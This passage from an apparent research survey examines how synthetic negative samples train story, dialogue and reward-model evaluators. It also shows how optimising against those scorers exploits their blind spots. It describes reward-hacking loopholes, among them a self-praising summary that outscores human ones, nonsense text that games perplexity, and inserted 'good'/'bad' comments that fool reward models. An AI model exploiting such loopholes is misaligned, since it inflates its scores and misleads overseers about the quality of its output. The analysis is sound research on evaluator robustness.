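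Suppose half of the training stories are spoiled. A trace appears in 80% of the spoiled stories and 2% of the human ones, and a contradiction that readers would notice appears in 60% and 2%. Within each class, the two occur independently. If $x$ is what the classifier can detect, the lowest average loss it can reach is

$$L_{\min} = -\sum_x P(x)\,\bigl[P(1\mid x)\ln P(1\mid x) + P(0\mid x)\ln P(0\mid x)\bigr],$$

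where $P(1\mid x)$ is the probability that a story is human given $x$.

| What the classifier can detect | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 |
| Contradictions | 0.46 |
| The trace | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.21 |

Learning to detect contradictions lowers the loss by 0.23 if there is no trace, but by only 0.11 if the classifier already detects the trace. The trace therefore removes more than half of the benefit of learning what the story means. A trace that appeared in every spoiled story and no human one would remove all of that benefit.

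### Typos and other harmless changes

One way to look for shortcuts is to change stories in ways that barely affect their quality. For OpenMEVA, Guan and colleagues made five such changes to human-written stories, labeled each original 1 and each altered copy 0, and computed the Pearson correlation between these labels and an evaluator's scores. A correlation near zero is best, because the scores should hardly change. The table includes the negated perplexity of GPT-2 trained on the same human-written stories.

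| Change | Example | UNION, ROCStories | Perplexity, ROCStories | UNION, WritingPrompts | Perplexity, WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | "orange" becomes "ornage" | 0.602 | 0.454 | 0.381 | 0.460 |
| Synonyms | "purchased" becomes "bought" | 0.219 | 0.331 | 0.108 | 0.296 |
| Paraphrases | "hired an attorney" becomes "employed a lawyer" | 0.111 | 0.274 | 0.039 | 0.227 |
| Punctuation | An inessential comma disappears | 0.082 | 0.148 | 0.218 | 0.382 |
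| Contractions | "I'll" becomes "I will" | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.019 | 0.085 |

The typos affected less than 2% of the words, or roughly one word per story, since the ROCStories texts in this test have about 50 words each. Yet UNION separated the misspelled copies from the originals slightly better than it separated good stories from bad ones in any of OpenMEVA's single-error tests, where its highest correlation was 0.563. An evaluator that returned only 0 or 1 would reach a correlation of 0.602 by accepting about 80% of the originals and 20% of the misspelled copies.

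The correlation does not show how far the scores fell. If nearly all the originals scored close to 1, even a small but consistent drop would produce a high correlation. This is also true of the single-error tests, so the comparison still holds.

Guan and colleagues attribute the result to the evaluator's vocabulary, since a typo can produce a word missing from it. They consider this a problem for almost all evaluators that process text as words or parts of words. The perplexity figures support this explanation, because GPT-2 reacted strongly to typos even though it had not trained on spoiled stories.

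UNION may also have learned to treat any odd wording as a sign of tampering, but this is conjecture. On ROCStories, UNION reacted to typos more strongly than perplexity did, which supports the idea. The reference-free part of RUBER, which also uses BERT but has unaltered human text as its negative samples, had a correlation of −0.01 for typos. That comparison is weak, because this evaluator barely responded to most kinds of bad story either. As Guan and colleagues point out, an evaluator that gave every text the same score would pass this test perfectly.

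Other figures in the table count against the conjecture. UNION was less sensitive than perplexity to typos on WritingPrompts. It was also less sensitive to synonyms on both collections, although its substitution rule also replaces words. A better test would be to train the same classifier only on reordered stories, which contain no odd wording within sentences, and check whether typos still lower its scores.

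Evaluators can react to harmless changes even when they were trained on unedited negative samples. Sai and colleagues took evaluators trained with random replies as negative samples, altered good replies, and counted how many the evaluators still accepted. Removing punctuation lowered RUBER-Large's acceptance rate from 81.7% to 72.9%, but DEB's only from 87.9% to 86.4%. Replacing words with synonyms lowered DEB's rate to 81.2%. So a reaction to a harmless change does not by itself show that an evaluator learned that reaction from a corruption rule.

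### Traces left by each method

UNION's rules sometimes break the grammar of a story. In the plot-based study, Ghazarian and colleagues show a version of the fishing story altered by UNION's rules, in which Jenny "unpack it up and went home". The program replaced "packed" with an opposite but did not put it in the past tense. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that such edits introduce artefacts that make the text unnatural. UNION's negation rule adjusts the verb, but it can still produce sentences that people would rarely write, such as "She ended up not going elsewhere", which is one of Guan and Huang's own examples.

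OpenMEVA gives some idea of how common the grammatical damage is. Guan and colleagues ran its automatically constructed examples, except those with typos, through a grammar classifier and discarded those it rejected. This removed about 22% of the ROCStories examples, whereas the classifier would reject only 3.5% of human ROCStories. If 22% is the rate for spoiled stories, an evaluator that checked only grammar would be right about 59% of the time on equal numbers of spoiled and human stories. That is better than guessing, but it would miss most spoiled stories, so grammatical damage alone cannot explain how well UNION does. On WritingPrompts, the classifier rejected half of the examples but would also reject 34% of the human stories, which contain a lot of informal English.

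Guan and Huang describe no such filter for UNION's training stories, so UNION could have learned from grammatical mistakes that OpenMEVA later removed from the test. This might partly explain why UNION did poorly there on some errors it had trained on, such as altered negations. Comparing its results with and without the filter would help settle this, but Guan and colleagues report only the filtered results.

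The plot-based evaluator could treat any part of BART's style as a sign of tampering. Adversarial filtering is meant to remove stylistic differences, but it won't remove a habit that all six of BART's candidate stories share.

In DEAM, the conversion to graphs and back could leave signs of tampering, because the paper describes it only for the negative conversations. The conversion changes the style as well as the grammar. The human conversations have missing apostrophes and careless punctuation, which T5 tends to correct. "Yeah thats weird lol" becomes "LOL, that's weird", and another "lol" becomes "laughing out loud". An evaluator could therefore learn to treat tidy text as a sign of a bad conversation.

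DEAM succeeds on shuffled utterances, so it does not depend entirely on such traces, but they could still affect its scores. If people in the test conversations typed more casually than the chatbots did, an evaluator that penalised tidiness would score the people higher. On the FED conversations, where people also had the best ratings, this would raise the correlation for the wrong reason. Ghazarian and colleagues do not test this.

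Text written entirely by people can contain traces too. In DailyDialog++, the misleading replies are longer than the good ones, averaging 13.8 words against 10.1. Sai and colleagues do not give the spread of the lengths, but if both kinds were normally distributed with a standard deviation of five words, an evaluator that only counted words and used the midpoint as its cutoff would be right about 64% of the time. The instructions may have caused the difference, since annotators had to work words from the conversation into irrelevant replies and may have needed longer sentences to do so.

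The random replies may have the opposite problem, because Sai and colleagues avoided short replies when drawing them. A short, generic reply could suit almost any conversation, so avoiding such replies reduces false labels, but it also makes a very short reply in the training data more likely to be a good one.

### Spoiled texts that are still good

A text can also carry the label 0 when nothing is wrong with it. Consider this invented story:

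*Rosa had Saturday off. She watered the plants on her balcony. She called her brother. She made a pot of soup. That evening, she fell asleep on the sofa.*

The three middle sentences make sense in any of their six possible orders. The story also makes sense if Rosa did not call her brother. UNION's program could make either change and label the result 0. About 20% of its spoiled stories have only been reordered and another 10% have only had a negation altered, so up to 30% could be mislabeled this way. The actual share is certainly lower, because many of these changes do damage the story.

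Among random replies, the share of false labels is probably between 3% and 7%, judging by the 5% that annotators did not confirm as irrelevant in Sai and colleagues' check. False labels at this rate need not do much harm. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the negative samples are ordinary good texts and the rest come from a distribution $b(x)$ of bad ones. With equal classes, the ideal score is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{p^{+}(x)}{(1+\varepsilon)\,p^{+}(x) + (1-\varepsilon)\,b(x)}.$$

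With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the highest possible score falls from 1 to about 0.95, but the texts stay in the same order.

The false labels from reordering are more harmful because they do not affect all good stories equally. If people could write a type of story with its sentences in any order, reordering one produces an equally good story of the same type. Since 20% of UNION's spoiled stories have only been reordered, the ideal score for such a story is at most $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. A story with only one sensible order can score close to 1. So UNION's training penalises loosely ordered stories, however good they are.

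False labels also make traces more useful to the classifier. If a spoiled story still makes sense, the classifier can't identify it as spoiled from its meaning, so it can reduce its loss only by finding a trace or memorising the story.

### Giving both classes the same traces

The most direct control is to produce positive and negative samples in the same way, so that style no longer separates the classes. For DEAM, a program could convert the human conversations into graphs and back without deliberately changing their meaning, and label the results 1. For the plot-based evaluator, BART could write the positive stories from undamaged plots.

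The conversion used in this control can itself introduce errors. In one of DEAM's examples, an utterance about pets that emulate their owner becomes "You have to tame them by emulating the owner." Some of the new positive samples would therefore be bad, and someone would have to check them. StoryReward nevertheless made a similar change by using a language model to write both stories in a pair.

*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) suggests that a classifier can find a trace in synthetic training data that language models do not learn to exploit. A classifier using only five surface features, such as the rate of rare words, ranked a correct passage above a wrong one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study then trained one model on the original data and another on paraphrased data meant to remove the trace. The first model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions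 was only 2.1 percentage points lower when the trace was misleading than when it was neutral. The second model's was 2.7 points lower, so training on the original data had not made the model more dependent on the trace.

This gives little reassurance about evaluators, because the trace was faint and the models had learned little overall. They answered at most 30% of the four-option questions correctly, and on the neutral version both scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

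### Matching length

A simpler way to deal with length is to compare only texts of similar length. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) did this for language models adapted to different tastes, keeping pairs of outputs whose lengths differed by at most 10%. A judge with the taste of a librarian preferred the librarian-style model's text in 54 of 55 pairs, while a judge with literary taste preferred it in 5 of 49. After the texts were also matched for reading difficulty, the counts were 33 of 33 and 3 of 34, so length and difficulty do not fully explain the judges' disagreement. But the study started from 500 inputs, so the matched pairs are a small and possibly unusual selection, and according to the paper, matching does not isolate the effect of length.

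Claims that texts match in length also need checking. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 pairs from the benchmark in *Beyond Correctness* and describes them as length-matched, although lengths in the full benchmark are uneven.

Evaluators that learn from preferences also need this control, so Fein and colleagues balanced their pairs by length. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that a preference for longer stories can grow as developers train a language model further. In judgments of which of two stories was more creative, the slope relating length difference to the choice rose from 0.005 for the base version of OLMo-2 to 0.108 for the final one, and from 0.121 to 0.202 for Zephyr. The base versions of OLMo-2 and Zephyr had preferred an intact story to its shuffled copy 95% and 88% of the time, respectively, so a judge can pass a shuffle test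 before further training strengthens its preference for length.

### Harmless edits as positive samples

A developer can also add harmlessly altered human stories to the training data and label them 1. If some stories labeled 1 contain typos and synonyms, an unusual word is no longer reliable evidence of damage. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on reward models in *reWordBench*.

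Wu and colleagues first found a clear sign of how the examples were made in RewardBench, a widely used test in which a reward model has to prefer the better of two answers. In its mathematics problems, the correct solution always gives the final answer in a box, and the wrong one always gives it under the heading "Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The fall shows how much the model relied on format, but its accuracy was still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it did not rely on format alone.

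In all, they tried 28 changes that should not affect which answer is better. The conventional reward model with the highest accuracy on the original test lost its lead after 18 of them. So an unnoticed trace can affect which model ranks first, as well as how well it scores.

Wu and colleagues then trained reward models with paraphrases that another language model had written. One version treated each paraphrase as an additional example with the same rating as the original. The other also penalised differences between the two scores:

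$$L = (f(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(f(x,y)-f(x,\tilde{y}))^2, \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

Here $f$ is the reward model's score, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\tilde{y}$ its paraphrase and $s$ the human rating. If the original scores 0.9 and the paraphrase 0.7, the second term adds 0.4 to the loss. The table shows accuracy before and after the changes in reWordBench.

| Kind of test | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Penalty for different scores |
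|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty worked better than the extra examples alone. It also helped with typos, irrelevant text and other changes that were not paraphrases, although the models had trained only on paraphrases. Accuracy dropped less after the changes partly because it was lower on the original tests. On safety, the model trained with the penalty was also less accurate on the altered texts (73.1% compared with 75.3%). On the other three tests, the penalty raised accuracy on the altered texts by three to four points.

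*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models that judge a robot's actions from images and written instructions. Training these models to give equal scores across paraphrased instructions made them more consistent and more accurate. This approach could also help story evaluators ignore signs of tampering, but only signs that appear in both the harmlessly edited text and the spoiled text. For example, adding typos to human stories would not hide that BART wrote all the negative samples.

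### Taking away the meaning

Another control is to remove the information a task is supposed to require and see whether a classifier still succeeds. The best-known example comes from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* describes earlier work in which models were given only the second sentence and still did much better than guessing. The labels must therefore have been partly predictable from how people wrote that sentence. The paper's audit applies the same idea to fake news, with a classifier given only an article's metadata. If that classifier succeeds, high accuracy on the full articles is poor evidence that a model can recognise false claims.

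Researchers have also scrambled or deleted words. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reviews studies in which inference models gave the same answer for many different word orders, and others in which models remained accurate after training on text with entire classes of words removed. The effect varied by task, and removing nouns and verbs reduced accuracy the most. Most of these studies predate today's language models, which may also have seen the test questions during training. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* therefore uses newly written questions to distinguish shortcuts from memorisation.

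An equivalent experiment on DailyDialog++ would hide the conversation and test whether a classifier could still separate good replies from misleading ones. A reply such as "I have enough time for my treadmill exercises" is wrong only because of what came before it, so a classifier that succeeded without the conversation would have to be using length, wording or some other pattern the annotators introduced. Sai and colleagues report no such test.

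A useful baseline for UNION would be a classifier that scores each sentence separately and averages the scores. It could detect a wrong verb form or an odd "not", but not a contradiction between two sentences. If it were nearly as accurate as UNION on the training task, most of UNION's success there could come from signs of tampering and faults within single sentences. Reordered stories would be a useful check on the classifier, which should do no better than guessing on them because shuffling leaves each sentence intact.

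The method of spoiling text can also bias a test, so it helps to use several. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) warns that a method may favour some evaluators by design. In tests on machine translation and speech recognition, it spoiled each output in four ways, reasoning that an evaluator's accuracy will vary widely between methods if one of them unfairly helps or hurts it.

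## Whether synthetic negatives still help, and whether scores survive optimisation

UNION's corruption rules imitate the errors of generators from around 2020, which often repeated or contradicted themselves within five sentences. Current language models rarely do either in stories that short, and in Tutone and colleagues' 2026 experiment, readers rated machine stories about as creative as human ones. An evaluator that mainly detects repeated phrases and stray negations will find few errors in such stories. Researchers still use synthetic negative samples, but they now usually have a language model write them.

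### What separates newer stories

StoryRMB, the benchmark of recent machine and human stories, gives some idea of what distinguishes better stories from worse ones today. For each of its 1,133 items, Xia and colleagues worked out which of five qualities most separated the preferred story from the three rejected ones. It was creativity in 26% of items, coherence in 23%, fluency in 20%, characterisation in 19% and relevance to the prompt in 12%. Coherence still matters, but another quality mattered more in about three quarters of the items. The underlying scores come largely from language models, and they measure differences between stories, so a story can lose on coherence and still make sense.

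Xia and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which stories by language models were three to ten times less likely to pass experts' tests than stories by professional authors. Tutone and colleagues used newer models and compared their stories with Reddit posts, which are a lower standard.

*DRE* gives an example of a dialogue error that no simple rule would produce. Someone asks about a weekend trip to Paris, and the reply praises the Great Wall and the Chinese food. The reply is fluent and still about travel, so only a reader who knows where the Great Wall is will notice the mistake. The example does not show how often current chatbots make such mistakes.

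### Real outputs mixed with GPT-4's errors

A language model can write faults of this kind on request. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TIGERScore*, combined them with the output of real systems. They trained Llama 2, an open language model, to list the errors in a text. For each error, TIGERScore gives the location, the type, an explanation and a penalty $s_i$ between −0.5 and −5. The text's score is the sum of the penalties:

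$$s = \sum_i s_i.$$

TIGERScore adds up the penalties for the errors it detects. A story with penalties of −1 and −3 scores −4. A text with no detected errors scores 0, the highest possible score, so TIGERScore cannot rank an excellent story above one that is merely correct.

TIGERScore's training data contain 42,484 examples from six tasks, including translation and summarisation but not story writing. About 25,000 are outputs from more than 50 real systems. In most of the others, GPT-4 wrote the faulty text, often by adding particular kinds of error to a correct answer. Jiang and colleagues wanted these examples to cover errors that the real systems seldom made. GPT-4 also wrote the error lists that TIGERScore learned to produce.

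To test the mixture, the researchers also trained the smaller version of TIGERScore on each source alone. The mixture gave the highest correlation on five of seven tasks, though on stories it did slightly worse than training on a single source. Its average correlation was about 20% higher than with real outputs alone and 31% higher than with GPT-4's errors alone. Part of the gain may come from having more examples, since the mixture was presumably larger than either source. GPT-4 also supplied some of the ratings used in the test.

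The larger version of TIGERScore nevertheless did well on stories. Its Kendall correlation with people's ratings of OpenMEVA's 1,000 ROCStories texts was 0.35, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4 when asked directly. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that TIGERScore orders about 68% of pairs as people do, compared with the earlier estimate of 64% for UNION, which had trained on ROCStories. But generators of the GPT-2 era wrote these stories, so the result does not show whether TIGERScore recognises the faults in stories by newer models.

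TIGERScore also reports many errors in good text. It reported at least one error in 54% of the human-written reference stories. When experts checked its comments on machine-written stories, they considered 66 of 95 reported errors reasonable. Some of the human-written stories surely contain mistakes, but a generator tuned to avoid every reported error would also learn to avoid things that are not errors.

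### Good answers to the wrong question

Asking a model for a bad answer can produce one that is too obviously bad. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer a user's instruction, then write a similar instruction and answer that one as well as it could. The second answer became the negative sample for the original instruction. RUBER's random replies are also sensible replies to other messages, but here the other message is deliberately similar. Because the same model writes both answers, an evaluator cannot tell them apart just by recognising machine-written text.

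Wang and colleagues used these pairs to train Llama 3 as a judge that explains its reasoning before choosing the better answer. Each round has three steps:

1. The current judge sees both answers in random order and writes 15 judgements.
2. A program keeps one judgement that picks the intended answer. If there is none, it discards the pair.
3. The researchers train the original Llama 3 on the judgements they kept, and the result becomes the judge for the next round.

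This procedure keeps pairs that the judge gets right at least once, unlike adversarial filtering, which keeps the negative samples that a classifier gets wrong. It probably removes many false labels, but also some of the hardest examples. As the judge improves, it should get more pairs right, so some of the difficult ones can return in later rounds.

After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same training with about 10,000 human-labelled examples reached 87.0%. In a single round, negative samples made by answering a different question gave 83.8% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for answers that a model was told to make bad. This supports the second view, that negative samples should resemble real failures, because a good answer to the wrong question looks more like a misunderstanding than a deliberately bad answer does.

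The judge improved less on tests that measure agreement with people. On MT-Bench, a set of human judgements of chatbot answers, agreement rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. GPT-4 reached 79.1%, so there may have been little room for improvement. On HelpSteer2, another human-labelled set, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The judge therefore moved closer to human opinion by less than its gain of 13 percentage points on RewardBench suggests. The training instructions mostly called for reasoning, so the results are also weak evidence of how well the judge would assess fiction.

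### How much GPT-4's replies added in dialogue

*DRE* uses synthetic negatives to train a small evaluator that corrects a large language model's score. The evaluator learns to place good replies closer to the conversation than misleading ones. Its results go into the language model's prompt, and a coefficient based on them then raises or lowers the language model's score.

The small evaluator mainly helps GPT-4 identify good replies. On DailyDialog++, GPT-4 rejected 97.4% of the misleading replies but accepted only 80.4% of the good ones. The small evaluator rejected 90.3% and accepted 91.8%. So the small evaluator adds little on the error that the negative samples represent.

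The next table separates the benefit of the small evaluator from that of GPT-4's replies. It gives Spearman correlations with human ratings on the PersonaChat and TopicalChat collections. "Human-written" means the small evaluator trained only on DailyDialog++, where people wrote the misleading replies. "With GPT-4's replies" means it also trained on good and misleading replies that GPT-4 wrote for PersonaChat and TopicalChat.

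| Language model and test | No small evaluator | Human-written | With GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, PersonaChat | 0.617 | 0.675 | 0.687 |
| Qwen 2.5, PersonaChat | 0.624 | 0.659 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek-R1, PersonaChat | 0.637 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.3, TopicalChat | 0.631 | 0.639 | 0.643 |
| Qwen 2.5, TopicalChat | 0.517 | 0.607 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TopicalChat | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.718 |

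Adding the small evaluator trained on human-written replies raised the correlation by 0.047 on average. Training it with GPT-4's replies added another 0.013. That gain is very small for tests of 600 replies each, especially as GPT-4's replies came from the same collections as the test.

The high correlations are also weak evidence that an evaluator can rank real chatbots. GPT-4 wrote the test replies for PersonaChat and TopicalChat under the same instructions as the training replies, and native speakers then revised them. Some replies were meant to be good and others to be misleading. An evaluator can therefore get a high correlation by separating the two kinds, even if it cannot rank two ordinary replies from a chatbot.

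### Why selection is a harder test than correlation

All of these tests apply an evaluator to existing texts, but developers also use evaluators to choose or shape what a generator writes. In best-of-$n$ selection, the generator writes $n$ texts and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In tuning, the developer trains the generator to produce high-scoring texts. Both methods favour texts that the evaluator overrates, even if such texts were rare at first.

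Suppose a generator writes stories whose value to readers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For 95% of them, the evaluator's score equals that value. The other 5% have a dramatic ending that requires a character who died earlier to be alive. The evaluator gives high scores to drama but cannot detect the contradiction, so it scores these stories 1, although they are worth 0 to readers.

Over all the stories, the evaluator's Pearson correlation with their value is 0.74, far higher than most of those reported for story evaluators. If $p$ is the share of flawed stories, the best of $n$ is sound only if all $n$ are sound, which has probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest of $n$ sound stories is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average, so the expected value of the selected story is

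$$V(n) = (1-p)^n\,\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

| Stories per prompt | Chance that the selected story is flawed | Average score | Average value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 96% | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of four stories helps. With 16, the developer would do better to pick one at random, although the average score of the selected stories is still rising. With 64, nearly every selected story is flawed.

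The harm comes from the link between the flaw and a high score. If flawed stories received the same spread of scores as the others, only 5% of the selected stories would be flawed, and the best of 16 would be worth 0.89. A blind spot therefore becomes dangerous when something that raises the score tends to come with an error that the evaluator misses.

Tuning can have the same effect gradually. Suppose the developer trains the generator on the winners from groups of four, and the new generator reproduces their 19% share of flawed stories. Another round of best-of-four selection raises the share to 56%, the same as best-of-16 selection from the original generator. A tuned generator can also learn to write texts that the original would almost never have produced. Synthetic negatives can protect against this only if the evaluator's training covers such texts or the evaluator generalises to them.

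### Insensitive scores and loopholes

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) stress-tested evaluators in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* by damaging human-written text in many ways and checking whether each evaluator's score fell. Some evaluators were insensitive to serious damage, and others had loopholes that let worthless text outscore good text. Loopholes are more dangerous when a generator is optimised against the score, because a generator that finds one can raise its score without writing anything useful.

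UniEval had a loophole that let text score well by praising itself. It learned from constructed good and bad samples to answer questions such as whether a summary is coherent, and its score is the probability it gives to the answer "yes". He et al. replaced real summaries with a message that included the sentence "Yes, this is a really coherent and consistent summary" and a claim of relevance. The message scored 0.905 on average, compared with 0.864 for human summaries.

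UniEval, the evaluator this happened to, agrees well with people on ordinary summaries. In Jiang and colleagues' later comparison, it had the highest Kendall correlation of any evaluator, 0.36, ahead of GPT-4's 0.29. Ordinary test sets don't include self-praising outputs, so the correlation could not have revealed the problem. ROUGE, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference, gave the message less than half the score of a human summary.

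Perplexity could be gamed in a different way. He et al. made nonsense text by joining four-word sequences picked at random from the ten most common in a collection of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2's perplexity was 4.5 for this text and 25.6 for real paragraphs, so a score based on predictability would rate the nonsense higher. Counting repeated phrases would have detected it.

Other evaluators missed damage because of their design. MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones, using a language model's representation of the last word of each text. With GPT-2 as the language model, replacing ten words at the start of each text with random ones lowered the score by 1.3%, while the same damage at the end lowered it by 99.4%. A generator tuned for this score could write almost anything at the start of a text without lowering it much.

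MAUVE failed a test with switched sentences when it used GPT-2 or RoBERTa as its language model, but passed when it used ELECTRA. ELECTRA learns to detect words that another model has substituted into a text, which is a form of training on synthetic errors, and He and colleagues suspect that this made it more sensitive. With ELECTRA, the score also fell steeply for small faults such as missing articles.

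Stress tests cannot replace human ratings. BLEU passed all of He and colleagues' translation tests, although newer evaluators agree better with human ratings. He and colleagues also warn that their synthetic errors do not cover real errors well, and that an evaluator that passes every test may still have blind spots.

### Repairing reward models with constructed examples

Reward models raise the same concern today, because developers use them to tune language models. Wu and colleagues expect trouble because reward models usually learn from small collections of judgements, so they can easily overfit to accidental patterns, and then have to score a much wider range of text. One test in their reWordBench benchmark adds the comment "bad" after every line of correct code and "good" after every line of incorrect code. Under the benchmark's more adversarial changes, many leading reward models did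 worse than guessing.

Training with paraphrases, which made reward models less sensitive to harmless changes, also helped them choose among answers. Wu and colleagues had a generator write 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model chose one. The paraphrase-trained model's choice beat an ordinary reward model's in up to 59% of comparisons. Generators trained on its choices also produced better output than those trained on the ordinary model's choices. However, Llama 3 judged all these comparisons, and it had also written the training paraphrases. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people might have judged differently.

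Paraphrases teach a reward model what to ignore, but not what makes an answer worse. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to teach both in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then makes a good answer worse in one of these qualities, or a poor answer better, while changing as little else as possible. The resulting pairs of better and worse answers are a modern version of UNION's human and spoiled stories.

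Such rewriting can also change an answer's length or style, so Crome adds neutral pairs. It attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Suppose one answer about volcanoes is accurate and the other contains a deliberate mistake. As answers to a question about income tax, both are useless, so a reward model that still prefers one is responding to something other than how well it answers the question. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss for a tie is

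$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\bigr].$$

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1 and to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Before training, Crome keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. Like adversarial filtering, this favours informative examples but may also favour mislabelled ones. Srivastava and colleagues also had a language model verify the pairs.

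The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma 2. Gemma 3, an open language model, generated the altered answers. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons designed to make a reward model rely less on features unrelated to the question.

| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 points |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.8 points |
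| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 points |

Crome was the most accurate on both tests, although it never trained on reWordBench's changes. Its accuracy still fell by 17 points after changes that should not affect which answer is better. When the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the altered answers, Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench.

Every version that included some kind of neutral pair did better than one trained only on improved and worsened answers. Constructed negatives were therefore more useful when the reward model was also trained on differences it should ignore.

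Srivastava and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ selection, using GPT-4 to compare the answers that different reward models chose. With four candidates per prompt, Crome's choice won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's choice and lost 14%. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. Excluding ties, it won about 67% in both cases, so the gap between wins and losses widened mainly because there were fewer ties. Crome's advantage was consistent, but these results are not evidence that it grows with the number of candidates, though it did grow in a separate safety test.

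### Selecting stories and asking people

In Guan and Huang's experiments and in OpenMEVA, UNION scored only stories that generators had already written. Those results do not show whether using UNION to select stories or tune a generator would give readers better stories. The earlier experiment with a generator that learned to recognise spoiled stories does not show this either, because that generator was not trained to raise an evaluator's score.

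The test in which StoryReward chose among 16 stories comes closer, because most of StoryReward's training pairs were constructed and people ranked the stories. But Xia and colleagues compared its choices only with those of other reward models, not with stories picked at random. StoryReward would also have looked good if a rival tended to choose poor stories, so the result does not show how much readers gain from selection. Fein and colleagues' test has a similar limitation, because it compared their reward model's highest-scoring stories with its lowest-scoring ones, not with ordinary ones.

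Xia and colleagues found a possible sign of what StoryReward overrates. They measured the kurtosis of sentence lengths, which is high when a story has a few sentences that are much shorter or longer than the rest. The stories StoryReward selected had higher kurtosis than the benchmark's preferred stories. Xia and colleagues suggest that StoryReward may have learned to treat this irregularity, which is typical of human writing, as a sign of quality. Such a bias may do little harm when StoryReward chooses among 16 stories, but a generator tuned to raise the score could learn to scatter very short sentences through every story, whether or not they improved it.
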